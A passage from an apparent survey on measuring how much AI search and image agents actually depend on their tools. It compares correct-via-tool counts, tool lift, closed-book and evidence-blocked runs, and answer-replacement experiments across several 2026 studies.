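Correct-via-tool (CvT) is 40%. The tool was needed for 23 correct answers, 15 matched and 8 unmatched, which the model got wrong without it. Accuracy is 60% with the tool and 42% without it, so tool lift is 18 percentage points. This is also the 23 questions answered correctly only with the tool minus the 5 answered correctly only without it.

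To get from CvT to need, we subtract the matched answers that the model could give anyway (false credit) and add the unmatched answers that it couldn't (missed dependence):

need = CvT − false credit + missed dependence = 40 − 25 + 8 = 23

This holds for any set of questions, because every correct answer either has a match or doesn't, and the model either gets that question right without the tool or doesn't. "False credit" here means only that the model would have been right without the page. It may still have read the page and copied the name from it in all 25 cases.

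In this example, CvT misclassifies 33 of the 60 correct answers but is only 17 points above need, because the 8 cases of missed dependence partly offset the 25 of false credit. With 8 of each, CvT would have equalled need exactly and still misclassified 16 answers. A match isn't a sign of need here, since matched answers needed the tool slightly less often (15 of 40, or 37.5%) than unmatched ones (8 of 20, or 40%).

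With only 100 questions, the lift is quite uncertain. If b questions are right only with the tool and c are right only without it, the standard error of the lift is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For b = 23, c = 5 and n = 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28 points. With a different set of 100 questions for each run, the interval would have been wider, about 4 to 32 points.

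As in the deletion experiments, some answers will change by chance. If the model gets a question right half the time with or without the tool, there is a 25% chance that it will be right only with the tool and a 25% chance that it will be right only without it. These chance differences tend to cancel out in the lift, but they inflate both the apparent need and the apparent harm.

### Gains and losses that cancel

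A small overall gain from using a tool can hide a large effect. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and things taken from real chat logs. Each model answered once without web search and once when required to search. The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if it had always kept the better of its two answers.

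GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with it, and 0.94 when only the better of the two answers to each question was counted. Averaged over all questions, the net gain of 0.01 from search therefore combines gains of 0.09 with losses of 0.08. Some of these changes must be chance, because GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1 and the better of two random attempts will usually beat the average. The open model GPT-OSS-120B ran at temperature 0, where chance should matter less. It scored 0.61 without search, 0.76 with it, and 0.81 with the better answer, so its gains were 0.20 and its losses 0.05.

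Wu and colleagues also grouped GPT-OSS-120B's answers into low, middle and high bands for factual accuracy. Of the 350 answers that were low or middling without search, 44% moved to a higher band with it. Of the 150 that were high without search, 32% moved to a lower band with it. A poor answer without the tool is therefore not enough to show that the tool will help, and an accurate answer can get worse with search.

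A tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions each, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same field that couldn't answer the question. For example, a model asked which instrument measures wind speed might have a tool for looking up the current weather.

| | Trials, out of 3,000 |
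|---|---|
| Right both ways | 1,889 |
| Right only without the tool | 1,056 |
| Right only with the tool | 16 |
| Wrong both ways | 39 |

Accuracy fell from 98.2% without the weather tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Each model answered each question only once per condition, but chance can't explain such a large drop from near-perfect accuracy. The effect varied greatly between models, with GPT-OSS 20B losing about one percentage point and Grok 4.1 Fast losing none.

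A closed-book run removes both what the tool returns and any effect of having a tool available. Flash-Lite could answer these questions from memory, but it often didn't when it had the tool. For a model like this, a closed-book run overstates how often it would answer correctly from memory after an unsuccessful search.

### CvT beside tool lift

Sun and Kazakov measured tool lift for four of their models, using pass@16 both with and without the tool.

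| Model | CvT | Lift at pass@16 | Questions used for lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only lists relations | 0.03% | −0.4 points | 500 |
| Weaker penalty, step 100 | 3.03% | +14.2 points | 500 |
| Earlier version | 3.77% | +11.4 points | 500 |
| Self-distilled | 5.81% | +11.5 points | 200 |

The model in the second row had the same reward as the earlier version but a weaker penalty, and its format had not yet broken down at step 100.

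CvT and lift both indicate that the tool didn't help the first model on balance. The model solved two fewer of the 500 questions with the tool than without it. This lift is much better evidence than the CvT, because a model that only lists relations has a CvT near zero whether or not the lists help it answer.

The two measures rank the other three models differently. The model with the lowest CvT of the three has the highest lift, and the self-distilled model has a much higher CvT than the earlier version but almost the same lift. The self-distilled model's lift was measured on fewer questions and at a lower temperature (0.7 instead of 1), so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

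The order by lift may also be due to chance. Sun and Kazakov give no margins of error for these figures, but we can calculate the smallest possible margins by assuming that no question was right only without the tool. These are about 3 points either way for the two positive lifts on 500 questions and more than 4 points for the self-distilled model. The results therefore don't show that any of the three benefits more from its tool than the others, or that a higher CvT goes with a higher lift, which we would hope to see if CvT measured need.

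Sun and Kazakov do not report the lift for the R-selfV model at its peak CvT of 9.57%, which would be the most useful comparison. If the lift was still near 11 points, most of the extra matches were answers the model could already give without the tool.

For the self-distilled model, we can also compare CvT with lift at a single attempt, which is closer to how CvT works.

| Attempts per question | With the tool | Without the tool | Lift |
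|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | 26.4% | 12.0 points |
| 4 | 44.2% | 32.0% | 12.2 points |
| 8 | 46.3% | 34.3% | 12.0 points |
| 16 | 48.0% | 36.5% | 11.5 points |

Missed dependence equals lift − CvT + false credit + harm, by the identity above. False credit and harm can't be negative, so missed dependence is at least 12.0 − 5.8 = 6.2% of all questions. The correct-via-memory label covers 34.1% of questions, so at least 18% of the answers with that label needed the tool. That share would rise to about 26% if all the matches on questions the base model could answer were false credit.

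These are rough estimates, because the lift comes from 200 questions and CvT from all 3,531. They also assume that the closed-book run is a fair measure of what the model could do without the tool. But if the lift is even approximately right, CvT detects less than half of the self-distilled model's dependence on its tool.

### Two agents that edit images

The most detailed paired comparison concerns image tools instead of search. Guo and colleagues, who supplied the earlier example of the glove in a street-food photograph, studied two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. Both answer questions about pictures and can write and run short programs to crop or enlarge an image or do a calculation.

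The researchers tested the agents on 15 benchmarks covering real-world photographs, text in images, charts, and mathematical and logical reasoning. They compared each agent with the same agent instructed not to write code, and with a separate model, the Pure-Text Reasoner. They trained this model on questions from DeepEyesV2's training data after rewriting the worked solutions to remove the tool calls.

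Removing the tools had no consistent effect on accuracy. DeepEyesV2's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, but rose from 37.8% to 43.1% on the mathematics benchmark WeMath. At least one of the two alternatives also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved.

Both percentages make the tools look less necessary than a direct comparison does, because they count a problem as solvable without tools if either the same model without its tools or the Pure-Text Reasoner solves it. The paper's per-benchmark results let us leave out the Pure-Text Reasoner. Without its tools, DeepEyesV2 solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with them, and Thyme solved about 91%. By this measure, about 15% of DeepEyesV2's successes needed tools, more than twice the 6.8% that the headline figure implies.

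Thyme's 96.0% is also weak evidence about its tools, because the model called a tool on only 804 of roughly 28,000 questions. Most of the overlapping questions are therefore ones it solved without a tool both times. Guo and colleagues avoid this in a second analysis of only the questions where the agent called a tool.

| Compared with the same agent without tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
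| Right both ways | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Questions with a tool call | 28,144 | 804 |

Lift on these questions was −0.1 points for DeepEyesV2 and +0.5 for Thyme. The tools may have corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong, but random variation between runs would also produce nearly equal gains and losses.

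Other results in the paper suggest that random changes were common. Thyme scored 48.3%, 50.6% and 47.2% on the benchmark LogicVista in three conditions that differed only in what happened to its tool calls. It never called a tool on that benchmark, so the conditions should have been identical. Across all the mathematics and logic benchmarks, Thyme called a tool on less than 1% of questions, but at least 10% of its answers changed between right and wrong when the researchers altered those calls. Random variation between runs must explain nearly all of these changes. Chance was much less of a problem on real-world photographs, where fewer than 1% of its answers changed.

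### Does the call matter, or what it returns?

Guo and colleagues altered those calls to test which part of using a tool affects the answer. In the format-only condition, they kept the code the agent had written but replaced the program's output with an empty placeholder. In the result-only condition, they removed the code and kept the output. The agent then wrote a new final answer.

| DeepEyesV2's score | Normal tool use | Format only | Result only |
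|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| DynaMath | 57.6% | 57.5% | 48.4% |

DeepEyesV2 did much better when it kept its code and lost the output than when it kept the output and lost its code. On DynaMath, losing the output made almost no difference. The paper concludes that this agent depends more on the form of the tool call than on what the tool returns.

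However, writing code may help the agent think even when running it adds nothing. To write a program for a geometry problem, the agent has to choose the right quantities and formula, and it still does this in the format-only condition. Once it has chosen them, it can often finish the calculation by itself.

Thyme's answers were slightly closer to normal in the result-only condition than in the format-only one, but most of the differences were under one percentage point. Thyme rarely called a tool, so most of its answers involved no tool call to alter, and this comparison is weak evidence about whether the result or the format mattered.

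Guo and colleagues also had another model read each trajectory containing a tool call and judge what the call contributed. It labelled a call a "genuine contribution" if the output was new and correct and the agent used it properly. This test is far stricter than looking for a match, but without tools, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems with that label and Thyme solved 79.4%. A judge may correctly identify that an agent used a tool's output, but it can't determine whether the agent would have solved the problem without the tool.

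We can't infer from these results how often a search agent needs its tool. An image tool usually works on a picture the model can already see, so the information is available even without the tool. A search tool can return facts the model has never encountered, so we should expect more of a search agent's correct answers to depend on its tool, especially on questions about obscure or recent facts.

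### How much can search agents answer without searching?

*LiveBrowseComp* includes closed-book runs of six models on four benchmarks that testers often use for agents with tools. Given four attempts per question, the models answered between 20.4% and 62.0% correctly, with an average of 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese benchmark of difficult web research.

Two models on BrowseComp show how much this can affect the meaning of a score.

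| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with tools (pass@4) | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Solved without tools (pass@4) | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Tool lift | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| Lift as a share of the possible gain | 51% | 62% |

MiniMax M2.5 scores higher with tools, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gains far more from them. This is partly because MiniMax could already answer 44.5% of the questions without tools, which left it less room to improve. Dividing each model's gain by its largest possible gain corrects for this and narrows the gap, but DeepSeek's gain is still larger.

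DeepSeek answered the closed-book questions with extended reasoning turned off, while some of the other models could use it. Its 20.4% may therefore understate how much it can answer from memory, and its lift may be too high. A fair measure of lift requires allowing a model the same amount of reasoning in both runs.

A model may get a high closed-book score without having memorised the benchmark. BrowseComp questions describe something through a series of clues, and a model with broad knowledge may be able to work out what fits them. A high closed-book score also doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed. Humanity's Last Exam, another of the four, tests expert knowledge and reasoning, so we should expect a good model to answer many of its questions without searching. But a score with tools on any of these benchmarks combines what a model knows with what it can find.

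### Building questions outside memory

One way to separate retrieval from memory is to ask about things the model can't already know. *LiveBrowseComp* asks 335 questions about recent facts, drawn from databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. Every model scored below 2% in a closed-book run.

With search, the 11 models tested scored 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary lists drops of 25 to 40 points, but the drops in individual scores range from 13.8 to 35.8. DeepSeek v3.2, which had the smallest drop, came last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions, ahead of several models that had beaten it by nine points or more.

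People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, in similar amounts of time, so the new questions don't seem to be harder for people. This is good evidence that much of the drop happened because the agents could rely less on memory. But all the agents used the same search service, which may cover recent and obscure pages less well than older ones, and that could also explain some of the drop.

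On questions like these, a score with search is a good measure of need. Tool lift is never greater than need, so a model that scores 28.0% with search and less than 2% without it must have needed the tool for at least 26% of the questions, or about 93% of its correct answers.

Memory can still help with parts of the search. One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and uses its severity score to identify an older vulnerability in an email marketing tool. The model must then give the year the older one dates from, which is 2020. Only the first step requires recent information. A model might remember the older vulnerability or guess a plausible year.

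Another approach is to change the names in existing questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, present a method called SeedRG that works in four steps:

1. A model maps the facts that connect the question to its answer.
2. It replaces each person, place or thing with another of the same type that models are unlikely to know, and makes the same changes in the question, the answer and the supporting passages.
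3. The program checks that the facts still connect in the same way.
4. It asks a model the new question three times without the passages, and rejects the question if any reply contains the answer.

Replacing names in HotpotQA questions and testing the result reduced GPT-5's accuracy without the passages from 50.0% to 1.4%. When the researchers instead asked a model to write new questions that would need the passages and to avoid common knowledge, GPT-5 could still answer 19.0% of them without the passages, so this instruction is evidently less effective.

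The new questions may also be harder or less coherent than the originals. When given the correct passages, GPT-5 answered 83.8% of the original HotpotQA questions correctly, but 43.2% of the new ones. We calculated these figures by adding the paper's accuracy without the passages to the improvement with them. We would expect some of this drop because memory can no longer make up for poor reading. But replacing names can also introduce contradictions, such as a passage that places a person in a city founded after their death. On QASC, a benchmark of science questions, accuracy with the passages fell much less, from 93% to 85%.

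Newer models can learn the answers to questions that earlier models couldn't answer from memory. Developers train new models on more recent text, which will include the events that *LiveBrowseComp* asks about. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers may also end up in training data, directly or through other datasets that reuse them. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can reverse this for a fixed set of questions. SeedRG can produce new versions with different names, while a benchmark of recent facts needs new facts. In either case, a closed-book score applies only to the models tested, so researchers need to repeat the run for each new model.

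### Using a failed run as a filter

Researchers can also use a closed-book run to remove questions from an existing benchmark. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) compared ways of giving models evidence for chemistry questions. They first asked the questions without evidence and dropped those that models could answer from memory, which left the cases where retrieval could make a difference.

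Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, used the same idea to test whether a second search was needed. To train a small search model, they wanted some examples in which a stronger model had searched twice and answered correctly. They reran the stronger model with a limit of one search and kept the example only if it then failed. Counting tool calls couldn't distinguish these examples from ones where the second search was unnecessary.

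Filters like these let some questions through by luck. If a model can answer a question correctly 10% of the time, it has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row, which would let the question pass SeedRG's filter. If the stronger model in the second study could answer a question half the time after one search, a single rerun would have a 50% chance of wrongly indicating that the question needs two searches. More attempts would remove more of these questions, but also some that the model had only guessed correctly.

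### When is an answer "known"?

The number of attempts matters just as much outside filters. Sun and Kazakov's self-distilled model answered 26.4% of questions without the tool at the first attempt, but 36.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Allowing 16 attempts instead of one therefore moves about a tenth of the questions from "unknown" to "known". The figure was still rising at 16, so there is no obvious stopping point.

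Single-attempt accuracy best shows how much the tool helps users, because they usually get one answer. More attempts can reveal facts the model recalls only some of the time, but they also give it more chances to guess correctly. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will get almost all of them right at least once in 16 tries.

A model should get the same number of attempts with and without the tool. If the self-distilled model had one attempt with the tool and 16 without it, its lift would appear to be about 2 points instead of 12.

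### Is the model without its tool still the same model?

A closed-book run measures what a model remembers only if the model answers as well as its memory allows when the tool is removed. A model trained to use its tool every time may not do this. The self-distilled model called the graph on every test question, and its training rewarded it for doing so. Without the graph, it may still write a call and get no response, or give a badly formatted answer. Those questions would count as needing the tool, even if the model could have answered them from memory. Guo and colleagues accept a similar limitation and describe their runs without tools as outside the conditions the agents were trained for.

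One comparison suggests that training didn't badly damage the self-distilled model's ability to answer without the tool. Without it, the self-distilled model answered 34.3% of questions at least once in eight attempts, while the base model answered 27.6% at least once in ten. The two figures come from different sets of questions, though, and the trained model may have gained partly by learning how the benchmark words its answers.

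Comparing a trained agent with a different model avoids having to run the agent without the tools it was trained to use. The Pure-Text Reasoner had never used tools, so it was at no disadvantage without them. But it was also trained on different solutions and fewer questions than DeepEyesV2, and may have learned things that DeepEyesV2 didn't. Its success on a problem shows that a similar model can solve it without tools, but doesn't show that DeepEyesV2 could have.

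A tester can also leave the tool in place and remove only the documents that support the answer, a method called evidence-blocked search. The agent can then work in its usual way, but it has to deal with searches that find nothing useful.

### From an average to a single answer

Suppose an agent names the architect Ruth Okkonen after searching, and without the search tool the model answers 2% of similar questions correctly. The agent probably needed the search, but the average doesn't prove that it did, because Okkonen may be one of the few architects the model can name from memory.

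Repeating the question helps, but ruling out a weak memory takes many attempts. If a model fails to name her in any of 16 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

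## What happens when the evidence is removed or changed?

A closed-book run removes both the tool and the retrieved text. To test the effect of the text alone, a tester can keep the tool and change only what it returns. The model then has the same instructions and can make the same calls, so a consistent change in its answers must come from the returned text. This comes closer to testing whether the model uses what it retrieves, but the model may also react to the change by searching longer or giving up, which also affects its score.

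In the Port Ansel example, a tester could remove every page that names Ruth Okkonen, replace her name with Edvard Lind's, or put the page that names her at the top of the search results.

### Searching when the answer isn't there

The evidence-blocked search in *LiveBrowseComp* uses BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of human-labelled documents. The researchers built a search index that left out every document labelled as supporting an answer but kept irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant to a question but don't help to answer it.

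| Right at least once in four attempts | No tools | Evidence-blocked search |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did much worse with a useless search tool than with no tool, so the measured benefit of a working tool depends heavily on which of these runs is the baseline. MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% with working tools, which is 28.5 points above its closed-book score and 65 points above its evidence-blocked score. The 65-point figure is rough because the 73.0% comes from searches of the live web. The closed-book comparison estimates what a user would lose by asking the model directly, while the evidence-blocked comparison estimates how much worse the same agent does when it searches and finds nothing.

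### Why did the agents lose answers they knew?

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to the agents' habit of searching to confirm a guess. When they find no support for the guess, they don't reliably give it as their answer. An agent might think of Okkonen, search for her, find no page that connects her with the library, and abandon the guess.

A rival explanation is that the hard negatives misled the agents. An agent that would have named Okkonen from memory might read a detailed page about the architect of Port Ansel's town hall and give that architect's name instead. *LiveBrowseComp* also mentions this possibility, but its scores can't show how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

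The instructions may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. For most models, the search prompt asked for rigorous research from several sources and said to avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent following that search prompt might decline to name Okkonen without a source, even if it remembered her.

Two other experiments suggest that models often withhold an answer when a tool returns nothing useful. In *MemToC*, the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 162 questions correctly without a tool. When a tool then returned only a message that the service was unavailable, the model answered 9% of them correctly, though it had no misleading documents to read. When the message refused permission instead, it answered 35% correctly. Here too, only the closed-book prompt required a best guess, so the instructions may explain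 part of the drop.

The other experiment used BrowseComp-Plus without a search tool. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, recorded a wrong closed-book answer from each model and put it back into the conversation as the model's own earlier, confident reply. With no documents, Qwen3.5 repeated that answer 95.4% of the time and Gemma 94.8%. When given text on the same topic that contained neither the old answer nor the right one, they repeated it only 37.9% and 50.0% of the time, respectively. Since the models often dropped a wrong answer without seeing the right one, they might drop a right answer just as easily.

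A tester could separate these explanations by running the blocked search with hard negatives, with only irrelevant documents, and with empty results, and asking for a best guess at the end of every run. If hard negatives caused the drop, accuracy should return to near the closed-book level without them, and many of the wrong answers in the hard-negative runs should be names from those documents. If agents drop whatever they can't confirm, accuracy should stay low even with empty results, and the trajectories should show agents proposing the right answer and then abandoning it. If the instructions were responsible, asking for a best guess should restore much of the accuracy in all three conditions.

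The system in *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) could run part of this test. It intercepts an agent's searches and has a language model write one document for each query. The tester sets how likely each document is to be relevant, factually correct and apparently trustworthy. When the probability of relevance is zero, every document concerns an unrelated question, so the agent sees no hard negatives. Rousseau and colleagues assume that current models can't answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory. That may be true of the smaller agents they tested, but the closed-book scores in *LiveBrowseComp* rule it out for large ones.

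### What does a 2.2% success rate measure?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied the same benchmark without removing anything. On the 366 questions described earlier, the agents that found a sufficient document were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. Because both groups faced the same questions, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues infer from the 2.2% figure that agents could rarely have answered these questions from memory. Three of their six agents, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also appear in *LiveBrowseComp*, where they solved 22.5% to 25.5% of questions without tools. The two results are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues ran each agent once per question, while *LiveBrowseComp* allowed four attempts.

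We can still estimate the range for single-attempt accuracy. A question counted as solved was answered correctly in at least one of its four attempts and at most all four, so average single-attempt accuracy must be between a quarter of the four-attempt score and the full score.

| Average of the three shared models | Lowest possible single-attempt accuracy | Highest possible single-attempt accuracy |
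|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| Evidence-blocked search | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Even the lowest possible closed-book accuracy is more than twice 2.2%. The inference could still hold for the 366 questions, which may be harder to answer from memory than the rest, and the 2.2% also covers three smaller agents, which may know less. But the 2.2% lies within the range for evidence-blocked search, the closer comparison because in both cases an agent searched and failed to find a sufficient document. It seems safer to treat the 2.2% as the rate at which agents answer correctly after an unsuccessful search.

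That rate can be far below the agents' closed-book accuracy, because knowing an answer can help an agent find a document that supports it. Suppose an agent can answer 20 of 100 questions from memory and finds a sufficient document for all 20 by searching for the answer it remembers. It also finds sufficient documents for 50 of the other questions, but not for the remaining 30. It may get none of those 30 right, even though its closed-book accuracy is 20%.

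Liu and colleagues also count a run as wrong if it ends without an answer. This happened in 16.5% of Kimi K2.6's runs and 38.0% of runs by Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the smaller agents. When an agent keeps searching until it runs out of space, the run doesn't show what the agent remembers.

Checking the inference means taking questions that agents answered after finding a sufficient document, removing all such documents, and asking again. Several closed-book attempts at the same questions would show how many answers the agents had in memory. Without that check, the 73.8% combines answers the agents learned from documents with answers they already remembered and used to find the documents.

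### Replacing the right answer with a wrong one

Removing a page can leave a model with no clear way to respond, while replacing the answer on the page gives it a specific answer to follow. If the model's answer changes from Okkonen to Lind when the name on the page does, the page clearly affects the answer. Researchers who study citations similarly plant words in cited passages.

*MemToC* applies this method to 542 factual questions, each with a verified answer and at least one plausible wrong answer of the same type. A model first answers without a tool and must give its best guess. It then gets the same question with the output of a completed tool call, which the researchers set to be right or wrong. They therefore know whether the model's first answer and the tool's answer are correct before they score the model's final answer.

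Asked who played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *MASH*, a model without a tool correctly answered Harry Morgan. The researchers then had the tool return McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, and the model gave that answer instead.

This was typical of the four instruction-tuned models, which had seven to nine billion parameters.

| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | What the model did | Share of cases |
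|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept its own answer | 6.5–17.1% |
| Wrong | Right | Gave the tool's answer | 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Gave the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0% |

The models usually followed the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Two annotators read 120 responses to incorrect tool results and found none that mentioned the disagreement between the tool and the model's own answer. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, kept its own right answer more often, but still only 21% of the time.

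Some of the abandoned answers may have been lucky guesses, since the models had to answer even when unsure. When the researchers presented the same value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated wrong values 35 percentage points less often and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. Rewording the instructions shifted the rate at which a model kept a right answer by 7 to 15 points, enough to change the models' ranking. The percentages therefore describe a model under particular instructions and can't be applied directly to a web search agent.

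*DeepStress* found more resistance to false evidence. Its agents answered many HotpotQA questions correctly from memory even when the system had set every document to be factually wrong. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so the agents had probably learned many of the answers. Rousseau and colleagues also told the document writer to introduce severe errors, which a knowledgeable model might detect more easily than one plausible wrong name. A few correct answers may also have come from accidentally correct text, since human judgements of factuality agreed with the intended label 85.5% of the time in a check of 50 documents.

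Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked for conflicts that arise by themselves. They asked seven models each question twice, telling them to use only memory the first time and only tools the second, and counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The questions came mainly from tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-4o's answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions, and those of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 83.2%. The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its results average 39.9%.

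A conflict in this study may come from the model using a tool badly or from random variation between the two attempts. *MemToC* avoids the first problem by supplying the tool's answer itself.

Cheng and colleagues then showed each model its two answers and asked it to choose. They define "tool bias" as the probability of wrongly following the tool when memory was right, and "memory bias" as the reverse. For GPT-4o, they report 41.7% and 41.9%, which would mean it favoured neither source. But the two figures add up to 83.6%, exactly the share of questions on which GPT-4o's two answers agreed. The same is true of five other models, and the seventh is off by only 0.2 points. Probabilities calculated from conflicts alone would hardly ever add up to the agreement rate, so the reported figures probably measure something other than what the paper defines. They are not good evidence of which source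 the models favour.

### When memory and the tool agree

Even a perfect conflict test can't show where an answer came from when the page and the model's memory agree. Suppose three models have all memorized that Okkonen designed the library. One always copies the page, another always answers from memory, and the third answers from memory unless the page contradicts it.

| The page names | Copies the page | Answers from memory | Answers from memory unless contradicted |
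|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Okkonen | Ruth Okkonen | Ruth Okkonen | Ruth Okkonen |
| Edvard Lind | Edvard Lind | Ruth Okkonen | Edvard Lind |
| Nobody | No answer | Ruth Okkonen | Ruth Okkonen |

A conflict test cannot distinguish a model that copies the page from one that answers from memory unless the page contradicts it. Both answer "Edvard Lind" when the page gives that name. When the page names Okkonen, which matches the second model's memory, the first model takes her name from the page and the second takes it from memory. A tester who saw only the conflict would wrongly conclude that both models took her name from the page.

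Removing the name distinguishes these two models, but the results are also harder to interpret with real models. As the blocked searches suggest, a model may give no answer after finding nothing, even if it would have used its memory had the page agreed. A model that copies pages and a model that withholds anything it can't confirm would then give the same response.

Agreement is also the most common situation for a capable model. In Cheng and colleagues' results, GPT-4o was right both with and without tools on 74.2% of questions, and right only with tools on 7.2%. It could therefore also answer about 91% of the questions it got right with tools by using memory alone. These are mostly school and university test questions, so the share should be lower for obscure facts. But wherever the share is high, conflict tests measure what a model would do in an unusual situation and don't show where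 most of its correct answers came from.

Replacing the name on a page can still show that an answer is at risk. If a model answers "Edvard Lind" whenever the page gives that name, a mistake on the page can produce a wrong answer, even if the model could have answered "Okkonen" without the page.

### Putting the right page in front of the agent

Pagadala and colleagues tested insertion with two search agents, Qwen3.5 on 25 questions and Nemotron on 26. They chose questions that the model had got wrong without tools, so that a good page could correct its answer. Each search listed five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open any of them and had up to 20 rounds of tool calls.

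In one condition, the researchers made a page containing the answer the top result of the agent's first search. In another, they gave the agent the decisive passages at the start and then let it search freely. They ran every condition with and without the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation, which is why the table shows percentages in pairs.

| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source when searching normally | 19% without the wrong answer, 8% with it | 24% without, 32% with |
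| Opened a decisive source when the right page came first | 38% without, 46% with | 40% without, 36% with |
| Accuracy gain from putting the page first | 10.0 points (95% interval −4.1 to 25.0) | 22.0 points (6.0 to 38.0) |
| Accuracy gain from giving the passages directly | 26.0 points (10.0 to 42.0) | 57.1 points (42.6 to 70.0) |

Both agents failed to open the decisive page in more than half of the runs where it was at the top of the list. They may have learned something from its preview, but the much larger gains from direct delivery suggest that they missed a lot. The preview is part of the tool's response, so if the answer appears there, the CvT program can find a match even though the agent never opened the page.

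Finding more of the documents that contain the answers doesn't guarantee more correct answers either. In a separate test on 100 questions, Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The agents retrieved 8.6 percentage points more of these documents, but accuracy changed by 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

To check that the content of the decisive passages caused the improvement, the researchers gave the agents neutral passages in another condition. The decisive passages raised accuracy by 22.4 points more than the neutral ones for Nemotron and 51.0 points more for Qwen3.5, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains.

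Even with the decisive passages, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer. When it gave an answer that the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. Its overall accuracy was low largely because it failed to finish, which someone testing evidence use could easily mistake for ignoring the evidence.

An earlier guess can also weaken the effect of good evidence. In the experiment without search tools, Nemotron answered 73.2% of questions correctly when it had passages containing the answer. It scored 57.2% with the same passages when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer. The other three models lost two points or less. For a model like Nemotron, a guess written before searching may affect the final answer even when the search succeeds.

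Insertion tests work well for showing whether a page can help, but they are less useful for tracing the source of an answer that an agent gave without any intervention. Pagadala and colleagues say their delivery test can't establish which evidence the model relied on. By design, the test also excludes questions that the models first answered correctly from memory.

### Calls whose results go unused

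A finer test replaces a single tool result and measures how this changes the model's leaning towards an answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models that enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. They replaced the part the model had requested with a piece of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. They kept all of the model's output up to that point, including the request, unchanged.

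For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the probability of the right option minus that of the most likely wrong one. If g is this gap, the contribution of the returned image is

visual evidence gain = g after the real image − g after the random image

Suppose the gap is 0.2 before the call, 0.7 after the real image and 0.6 after a random one. The model becomes much more confident in the right option after its call, but only 0.1 of the 0.5 increase depends on what the image shows.

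The agent DeepEyes behaved much like this. The gap rose by an average of 0.412 with the real image and 0.359 with a random one, so about 87% of the increase remained when the image was useless. Making the call, or reaching that point in the text, seems to have mattered more than what the call returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the gap rose by 0.200 with the real image and hardly at all with a random one.

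Wang and colleagues label a run "Calling Without Looking" when the returned images appear not to contribute to the answer. A run belongs in this category if the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or if no call had a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01. The table shows how common these runs were on a benchmark of fine visual detail, along with accuracy when the researchers replaced every returned image with a random one.

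| | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy with random images | Calling Without Looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 72.8% of runs |
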